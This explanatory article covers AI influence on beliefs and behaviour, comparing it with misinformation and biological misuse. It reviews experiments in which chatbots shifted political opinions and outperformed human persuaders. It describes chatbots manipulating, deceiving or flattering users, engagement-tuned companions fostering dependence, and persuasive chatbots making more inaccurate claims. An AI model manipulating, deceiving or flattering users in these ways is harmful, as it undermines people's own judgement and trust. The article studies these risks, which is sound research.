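# AI influence on human beliefs and behaviour, compared with misinformation and biological misuse

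## What AI influence means, and how it differs from misinformation and biological misuse

AI influence is the effect that artificial intelligence systems, especially chatbots such as ChatGPT, have on what people believe and do. Examples include a campaign using a chatbot to win votes and users slowly picking up a chatbot's turns of phrase. People who build and study AI often discuss this danger alongside the risks that AI will spread falsehoods and that it will help someone make a biological weapon.

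Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has stated the worry several times. In a social media post of 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, he predicted "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and expected strange outcomes from it. The entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive machines would win over a great many people, perhaps including himself, as Tadepalli (2026) records in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

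In an interview on 10 September 2025, the American commentator Tucker Carlson asked Altman which downsides of AI worried him. In The Singju Post's transcript, Altman says that models are getting very good at biology and could help someone engineer another pandemic like COVID-19, but that many people in the industry are working on that danger because they can see it. He worries more about effects nobody has foreseen. As an example, he said he had noticed real people starting to write like chatbots, which have a recognisable rhythm and perhaps overuse em dashes. He called this "not a big deal", but earlier in the conversation he said that he loses most sleep over very small decisions about how a model behaves, because hundreds of millions of people talk to it.

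A month later, Altman developed this idea in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, on Conversations with Tyler. He said most thinkers on AI safety fear either bad people using AI or an AI that deliberately seizes power. He found it scarier that one model, talking with the whole world, might subtly convince everyone of something with no intention behind it. Cowen replied that, in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

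Altman's 2023 prediction and his 2025 remarks are different claims. In 2023 he predicted a machine that could win arguments no human could win. His later worry was that AI could influence people without any persuasive skill, by slightly tilting its answers to an enormous audience. Evidence against one claim therefore doesn't refute the other. Neither statement is itself evidence. Altman sees more of how people use chatbots than almost anyone, but he also has a commercial interest in his product seeming powerful.

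### Persuasion, manipulation and neighbouring terms

Researchers at Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and several universities have defined the terms in the most detail. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Persuasion may be honest or dishonest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restates these terms and adds nudging. The examples in the table are invented and all involve a bank using a chatbot to sell a savings account.

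| Term | Meaning | What the bank's chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | Shows the account's interest rate and fees beside those of rival banks |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, and so weakens the person's own decision-making | Works on a lonely customer's fear of a poor old age until she signs |
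| Deception | A form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief | Quotes a rate that the bank does not pay |
| Coercion | Threats or irresistible incentives that take away free choice | Threatens to close her current account |
| Nudging | A change in how the options are laid out | Presents a form with "yes" already ticked |

The boundaries between these categories are less firm than a table suggests. El-Sayed and colleagues include default options among the mechanisms of persuasion, while the later paper treats nudging as separate from manipulation. An appeal to emotion isn't necessarily manipulative either, since good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. A smoker frightened by accurate figures on lung cancer has not obviously been manipulated. A speaker can also combine rational persuasion and manipulation, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach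 who cites sound health research and also shames the client about his body.

Other researchers define these terms differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits persuasion to giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues use the wider sense of persuasion, which includes manipulation, for their results because both honest and manipulative cues can change a belief, and the change alone does not show which kind caused it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises that manipulation is covert, in that it often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to bypass deliberation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which covers AI agents that influence one another, treats deception as separate from persuasion rather than as a form of it. It defines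 persuasion as changing which action the target prefers, deception as changing the facts the target reasons from, and coercion as changing the negative consequences of the target's options.

Definitions of manipulation that require intention are hard to apply to a machine. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a common philosophical definition in which the manipulator must act "intentionally and covertly". Their own definition of a manipulative output refers instead to the output's likely effect on a person's beliefs and judgement, so it applies to a chatbot whether or not a chatbot can intend anything.

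The same researchers distinguish harm from the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. They argue that manipulation always involves process harm because it bypasses the person's reasoning, even when the outcome is good. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, as when someone accepts sound arguments for a healthier diet and then develops an eating disorder.

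El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. Developers can also examine a model's sentences before release, but they can't see what later happens to its users. But a check for manipulative sentences would pass a system that used sound arguments to move millions of people in one direction. Akbulut and colleagues measured both process and outcomes, and found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it influenced people.

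### Who or what does the influencing

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, distinguishes deliberate manipulation from accidental influence, and further divides the deliberate kind by who is in control.

In the most familiar case, a person uses AI to persuade someone else. Fraudsters use it to write messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords, and political actors may use it to spread extremist views. The company that built the model is at most a supplier here, and it can close the user's account.

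A company can also use its own AI product to influence users. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI chats or to deploy AI sales agents. Altman told Cowen that if ChatGPT took payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one, it would probably be catastrophic for its relationship with the user, but that a commission on bookings was probably fine if it didn't affect the ranking. A 2026 Center for Digital Democracy report on children and teenagers describes commercial systems that observe young users, infer what persuades them and generate messages to match, often with no sign that they are selling something.

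Other influence is unintended, such as Altman's em dashes and much sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Some cases are borderline. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which products that developers had tuned for engagement, including some AI companions, fostered dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. The developers wanted people to keep talking, but presumably few of them wanted these effects.

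Who is responsible for AI influence depends on its source. A fraudster's account can be closed and a company can be made to disclose its sponsors, but an accidental bias has no culprit, and someone has to measure its effect on users to discover it.

### Three risks that overlap

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone reads it, but influence exists only if somebody's beliefs or behaviour change.

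In biological misuse, AI helps someone with a physical task, such as making a biological weapon. The help doesn't have to change anyone's mind, because the person asking already wants the weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems can explain how to obtain pathogens and troubleshoot laboratory errors, but equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures remain obstacles for a novice. Researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they would have had, such as an internet search.

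True statements can be used to manipulate people. For example, a chatbot could describe every genuine injury that followed a vaccination and omit the millions of people who had the same vaccine without trouble. A fact-checker would find nothing false in its account. El-Sayed and colleagues count such cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion. False statements can also fail to influence anyone. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' investigations into influence operations (organised and usually covert campaigns to sway a public) found little evidence that people widely shared the content.

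The three risks can still overlap. A false claim that persuades parents to refuse a vaccine is both misinformation and influence. An attacker who used a chatbot to persuade a supplier's employee to release restricted material would be using influence for biological misuse.

### From a persuasive system to a changed society

For an AI system's ability to persuade to change a society, its messages must reach people, who must pay attention, change their minds, keep their new views and act on them. Those actions must then push in the same direction rather than cancel out.

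AI makes messages cheap to write, but Bengio and colleagues point out that reaching people with them often costs more than writing them. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching voters. It still comes to $48 to $75 for each voter a language model persuades, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Simon thinks that making a message persuasive is easier than winning attention or changing a settled view.

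The steps can shrink an effect quickly, as in this example with invented numbers. A campaign's chatbot texts 1,000,000 voters, and 2% of them reply, which starts 20,000 conversations. These change the intended vote of 3% of the people who replied, or 600. Half of the 600 drift back before polling day, and two thirds of the remaining 300 turn out, so the campaign gains 200 votes. A chatbot twice as persuasive would gain 400. At the last step, an opposing campaign with a similar chatbot might cancel either gain.

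This arithmetic supports Cowen, and Tadepalli uses much the same reasoning when he argues that success in studies has not carried over to elections and social media, but he sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform. A chatbot that people already use every day does not need to buy reach or attention. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people who use leading AI systems each week, and these people come with questions and read the answers. If one model tilts all its answers the same way, no rival campaign automatically cancels the tilt. The early steps therefore hinder an outside persuader far more than they hinder a company with a popular chatbot, or an accidental tilt in that chatbot's answers. In both of the latter cases, changing people's minds is still difficult.

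### How an experiment measures a shift

Most of the experiments concern that middle step, the change of mind. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, ask participants to rate their belief on a topic from 0 to 100, exchange at least five rounds of messages with a model, and then rate their belief again. Answers can also change because people think again or read the question more carefully the second time, so the researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group that does not talk to the model. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything else, apart from chance differences.

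Take eight people and the claim that a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. A random draw puts four in each group.

| Group | Ratings before | Average before | Ratings after | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26, 26, 66, 66 | 46 | 30, 30, 70, 70 | 50 | +4 |
| Conversation | 26, 26, 66, 66 | 46 | 40, 40, 80, 80 | 60 | +14 |

People who used the chatbot moved by 14 percentage points on the agreement scale, and the control group moved by 4 without it. The chatbot's estimated effect is therefore 14 − 4 = 10 percentage points.

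Whether 10 points is a lot depends on how much people differ to begin with. The standard deviation (SD) expresses this as a typical distance from the average: take each person's distance from it, square the distances, average the squares and take the square root. For the control group's final ratings this gives

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{(30-50)^2+(30-50)^2+(70-50)^2+(70-50)^2}{4}} = 20$$

The shift of 10 points is then half a standard deviation. Researchers often report results in this form so that readers can compare studies that used different scales. (When they estimate the figure from a sample they divide by one fewer than the number of people, which hardly matters with thousands.)

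Eight people are too few to prove anything. With a standard deviation of 20, chance alone typically separates the final averages of two groups of four by about 14 points, which is more than the effect. With 1,000 people in each group, that gap falls below 1 point, which is why persuasion studies recruit thousands.

An average also doesn't show how much each person changed. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. "Percentage points" can also refer to a difference in the share of people who acted, rather than the distance people moved on a scale. If 20% of a control group and 25% of the conversation group sign a petition, the effect is 5 percentage points.

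The size of the measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, the control group reads information cards that favour one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A comparison with a group that read nothing on the topic would measure the combined effect of the arguments and the conversation, which would probably be larger.

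## Experiments on whether a conversation with a chatbot changes opinions

The largest experiments on whether talking to a chatbot changes opinions appeared in two papers in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had chatbots argue about policies with British adults (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*). Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots campaign for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Both teams found that a few minutes of typed conversation changed the opinions people reported. The average shift was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale in Britain and under 3 in the United States, but the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

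### Arguments about policy in Britain

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Each participant received a political position at random, rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. They then talked to one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a fixed side. Participants had to complete two rounds to earn their fee and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven rounds and nine minutes before answering the same questions again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

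The 707 positions covered subjects such as health care, immigration, housing and defence. This breadth is a strength because a chatbot might argue well about one subject and badly about another.

The paper reports 76,977 participants, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) also gives a figure of nearly 77,000. That total adds together the participants in three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), so it counts many people more than once. Prolific's account records show 42,357 different people.

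Conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. Participants who had disagreed with that side at the start moved 15.2 points on average. They had more room to move than someone whose agreement was already at 90.

Some participants in the first and third experiments read a fixed 200-word message written by an AI model instead of having a conversation. In the first experiment, the message moved readers' opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people's opinions by 2.9 points more. In the third, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the larger GPT-4.5 moved them by 3.6 points more. The paper reports these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1.

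The comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage came from the back-and-forth. The conversations lasted nine minutes, while a 200-word text takes about a minute to read. People who chatted also saw far more material, so a longer text might have narrowed the gap.

### What made a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. The table shows how many points each change added to the shift in opinion.

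| Change | Comparison | Extra shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | +1.6 |
| Different training by the developer | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | With selection against without | +2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | With selection against without | +0.6 |
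| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | With this training against without | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Against a plain instruction to persuade | +2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | With the information against without | +0.4 |

The figure for size comes from a line fitted through the results for all the models. If computing power grows by a factor of $k$, the line predicts

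$$\text{extra shift} = 1.59 \times \log_{10}(k)$$

so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points. That is less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size.

Much of the slope comes from small open models (which anyone can download and modify). The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points, and the largest open model, with 405 billion, by 8 to 9. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although outsiders estimate that those two are considerably larger. Developers train their models in different and undisclosed ways, which could hide an effect of size. The line is therefore a weak basis for predicting how persuasive models released after May 2025 would be.

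The researchers tried two ways of training chatbots to be more persuasive. One was to retrain open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other was to train a separate model, on 56,283 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. In this method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to have the largest effect.

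Selection raised a small open model, Llama3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build a highly persuasive system and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. That is plausible, but the model that selected the replies in this experiment was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. Someone avoiding OpenAI would need another model to select replies, and tens of thousands of recorded conversations to train it on.

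#### Facts as the main ingredient

Each chatbot also received one of eight instructions at random. The plainest, "Be as persuasive as you can", shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 points. An instruction to present facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points. Two techniques that campaigners have used on doorsteps did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which connects an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. The researchers warn that these techniques may work better when humans use them, for example if people find an AI less empathetic.

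Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, follows the same pattern. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The researchers estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested. They randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also have changed the tone or length of the replies.

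The extra claims were less reliable. An AI system with web search, which the researchers checked against two professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all 466,769 claims as more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a Llama model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information. That test is fairly weak, though, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

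To estimate what a determined campaigner could achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of chatbot model, training, instruction and personal information. These conversations shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They contained about 22 checkable claims each, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

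### Chatbots as election campaigners

Lin and colleagues studied preferences between political candidates, which people usually hold more firmly. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and reported how likely they were to vote. Half chose the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the other half chose a personal quality, such as integrity. Both groups explained their choice in writing. A chatbot with access to these answers then argued for Harris or Trump over three rounds, searching the internet when necessary. Afterwards participants rated the candidates again.

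The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. There they also tested chatbots that had to argue without facts or evidence.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap between the two opposed chatbots, in points on the preference scale | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
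| The same gap when the chatbots avoided facts | Not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Reported votes, in percentage points | Harris +3.1, Trump +2.2 | Carney +8.4, Poilievre +9.8 | Trzaskowski +9.5, Nawrocki +6.3 |

Except in the row on avoiding facts, the Canadian and Polish results are for the standard chatbot, which 766 Canadians and 523 Poles used. The last row compares how many people said they would vote for a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot with how many said so after talking to the opponent's.

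The presidential and Canadian experiments had no neutral control group, so the gap between their groups combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. If both Canadian chatbots were equally effective, each accounted for about 5 of the 10 points, a smaller effect than the British 9.4, which compares people who argued with a chatbot with people who had no such conversation. The Polish figure is also a gap between two opposed chatbots.

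The American average also combines different effects on supporters and opponents. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. A candidate's own supporters had less room to move, but their stated likelihood of voting rose by 2 to 3 points. The Canadian experiment found no such increase among supporters overall.

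Americans may have moved less because they already knew a lot about Harris and Trump. A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation. Strong opponents of the proposal who talked to a chatbot in favour of it ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those who talked to a control chatbot. Among people without a strong view, those who talked to the chatbot in favour ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one against. The groups had only 99 and 193 people, but the effects were far larger than those for the presidential candidates.

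Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare the results with political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. One of the journal's referees was more sceptical, and pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 hasn't conceded much. The referee, whose comments appear in the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' paper, also asked how many people had switched sides. The reported votes in the table partly answer this by showing that some people changed their stated choice, though the American and Polish vote analyses were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to them in advance.

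#### Accuracy on each side

Lin and colleagues also checked thousands of the chatbots' statements. Most were accurate, but Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots campaigning for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those campaigning for left-leaning ones. The pattern held across countries and models from different developers, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models learned unevenly about the two sides.

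The fact-checking could also explain part of the imbalance. Another referee asked whether "Trump managed the pandemic well" is a factual claim or a judgement that nobody can fact-check. If the checking system rated many such judgements, its own leanings would affect the scores. In any case, inaccuracy did not stop the chatbots from persuading people, since the one arguing for Poilievre in Canada gained at least as many reported votes as the one arguing for Carney.

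### The dispute over personalisation

The British results give little support to the common fear that AI will be persuasive because it can tailor its arguments to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the participant's opening rating and written explanation. In later experiments they added nine further facts, including age, party and trust in AI, and used the information to train the models or to select replies. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points to a shift of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point. The gain is unlikely to be chance, given the number of participants, and the researchers note that even small effects can matter at scale.

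Matz and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). They found that messages ChatGPT wrote to match a psychological profile, such as a personality trait, were more influential than messages that did not match one. Hackenburg and colleagues place the paper among the works that emphasise the power of tailoring.

Matz and colleagues use "personalisation" to mean matching a message's style or content to the reader's psychology, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues use it to mean giving the model information about a person, with no restriction on how the model uses it. A chatbot given the information that a woman is 45 and votes Labour will not necessarily identify what kind of argument suits her temperament.

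They also compare personalisation with different baselines. Unlike an untailored advertisement, an untailored chatbot still responds to what the user types. If a nurse writes that she is worried about waiting times, the chatbot can address them without having seen her profile. Her profile can then add only what she hasn't revealed in the conversation. This probably explains part of the disagreement, and it means tailoring could matter more for static messages than for chatbots.

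The British experiments tested moral reframing, which resembles psychological matching because the chatbot is told to appeal to the listener's core values. It worked less well than simply telling the chatbot to persuade. This counts against the idea that matching is powerful in conversation, at least with the models of early 2025.

Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment is less informative because its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit from personalisation. Removing personal information from the chatbot reduced the gap between candidates from 9.9 points to 8.4. That difference could easily be chance, but the true change could be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3.

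### What remained after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first experiment one month later. Those who had talked to GPT-4o still differed from the control group, but by much less.

| | Immediately | After one month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first set of positions | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Conversation, second set of positions | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
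| Static message, first set of positions | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

The short static message had lost less of its effect after a month. The paper's main text correctly presents the follow-up as evidence that conversation changes attitudes durably, but by then the conversation had almost no advantage over the static message on the same positions. The estimate for the static message could be wrong by about 1.5 points in either direction, so conversation may still have a modest lasting advantage. For a campaign that cares about a vote several weeks away, the one-month comparison matters more than the immediate one.

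In the United States, about a third of the effect remained after a month, which would be about 1 point of the original 2.9-point gap. The British and American fractions aren't strictly comparable because the two teams calculated them differently. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the treated and control groups again at follow-up. Lin and colleagues estimated how much of each person's immediate change remained a month later, using the 84% of participants who returned.

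Vargiu and Nai see the remaining third of the effect as an answer to the objection that the shifts in opinion are fleeting. But the effect of a single conversation shrank by more than half within a month in both countries.

### What the design can and cannot establish

Because both teams assigned participants at random, they can attribute the changes in people's answers to the conversations. Dropout can undermine this conclusion if people who dislike the chatbot's side leave before the final questions. In each British experiment, fewer than 4% of participants left after assignment. When the researchers assumed that none of these people had changed their minds, the main results were almost the same.

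The participants had signed up to take surveys and agreed to a study that might involve an AI, so they were not a random sample of voters. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their main results to match the British census by age, sex and education and found much the same effects, but the census doesn't record how willing people are to argue with a chatbot. The researchers say it is unclear whether people would sustain such demanding conversations outside a survey.

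This could bias the results in either direction. One referee suspected that people willing to chat with an AI are more open to its arguments, which would make the measured effects too large for the general public. In Canada, an exploratory analysis found larger effects among people who trusted AI more. But people who trust AI are presumably the most likely to ask it about politics, so the experimental average could understate the effect on them.

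Comparing people who talked to a chatbot with people who had no persuasive conversation does not show whether a human could have been as persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) examines this question with champion debaters.

#### Whether participants were just being polite

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and changed their answers to please them, without changing their minds. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Asking the same question before and after a conversation makes the study's purpose fairly easy to guess.

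Accounts differ on what the participants knew. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues write that in the American experiment they told participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They revealed the instruction to persuade only afterwards. The chatbot's purpose would still have been obvious to participants, because it praised one candidate for three rounds.

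The differences between conditions are the best evidence that participants weren't just moving their answers to be helpful. If they were, they should have done so for any chatbot that clearly took a side. But the British shifts ranged from 1.2 points with the weakest model to 11.8 with the strongest, though the weakest may have written so badly that participants couldn't tell which side it was on. In Poland, chatbots that avoided facts promoted the same candidates as the others, but the gap fell from 9.9 points to 2.2. Politeness alone can't easily explain these differences, but it could still have added something to every result, so the comparisons between chatbots are more trustworthy than the absolute size of the shifts.

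The follow-ups are weaker evidence against a demand effect. After a month, a participant who only wanted to please the researchers would have to remember which way the chatbot had argued. But some may have remembered, or may have wanted to stay consistent with their previous answer.

Neither paper includes a direct test for demand effects. A measure of behaviour would help, because signing a petition or giving away money takes more commitment than moving a slider. One referee criticised Lin and colleagues for asking people how they would vote without checking whether anyone turned out or donated.

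## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

People can also change each other's minds in a short conversation, so researchers have given chatbots and humans the same task to compare how well they persuade. Until mid-2025 the results were mixed. A larger set of experiments, published in June 2026, matched newer models against champion debaters and professional fundraisers. AI won every contest except one in which the researchers slowed it down.

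### Ordinary people against GPT-4 and Claude

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) arranged 600 ten-minute online debates among 900 participants. Each participant received a proposition at random, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Half of the opponents saw basic personal data about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

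The researchers expressed the results as odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with human opponents who had no such data. Two equally persuasive debaters would each come out ahead half the time, which makes the odds 1 to 1. An increase of 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, or

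$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 64.4\%$$

GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without personal data, its odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper originally concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, retracted that conclusion after finding a calculation error. GPT-4 still did better with the data than without it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. So the experiment doesn't contradict the British finding that tailoring adds little to a conversation's persuasiveness, although it is too small to rule out a large benefit from tailoring.

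The design of these debates limited both GPT-4 and the human debaters. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the humans wrote more. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), reports that participants received a flat fee of £2.50, so the humans had little reason to try hard. Participants also had to argue for an assigned side, which may have hardened their views. They tended to move towards that side in every condition except the one with personalised GPT-4.

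In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders a bonus for success. In their main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, which was either a person or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or the wrong answer.

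Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. These percentages include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so it is more informative to compare accuracy with that of people who worked alone, who answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human when the persuader argued for the right answer, and fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human when the persuader argued for the wrong one.

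A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, found a smaller overall lead of about 3 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, so the comparison was not randomised.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point with each question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments followed its advice less often afterwards, while human persuaders did not lose trust in this way. But Claude argued for a wrong answer about half the time, probably much more often than people catch an everyday chatbot in an error.

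Liu and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the transcripts. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the humans, and used more words of complete certainty, such as "definitely" and "absolutely". In their statistical analysis, this confident vocabulary accounted for part of Claude's lead more reliably than length did. The researchers did not randomly vary either feature, though, and they note that confident words may accompany some other quality of the model's writing.

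### Why the early results varied

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the experiments that had directly compared AI with humans by May 2025. Seven studies met the criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results, including those of Salvi and Liu and their colleagues. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference that could easily be due to chance.

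The results varied widely around that average, and chance could not account for about 76% of the variation. The type of model, the format (conversation or static message) and the subject did not explain the differences individually, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In this combined analysis, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in static messages, and better on health than on politics.

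The combined result is weak evidence because the analysis estimates six quantities from only 12 results. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting chance patterns in the data. Model, format and subject also overlap. All five results for GPT-3 models came from static messages and all three for Claude came from conversations, so an apparent difference between these models could be due to format. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its static messages were about health. After adjusting for format and subject, the analysis even estimates that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

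Still, format plausibly matters, because a static message can't answer an objection and gives a model less chance to use its speed. An average difference near zero across such different tests therefore doesn't mean that humans and AI are equally persuasive in conversation, and it doesn't cover models released after the studies ended.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (revised as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used newer models and much stronger human opponents. Most of the team work at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Hackenburg also led the British experiments of 2025. In the first three new experiments, the AI persuaders were told to argue with facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

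Between October 2025 and May 2026, the team held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, many of whom took part more than once. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

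AI moved participants by 12.9 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of humans also changed opinions, but by less.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice and 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
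| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

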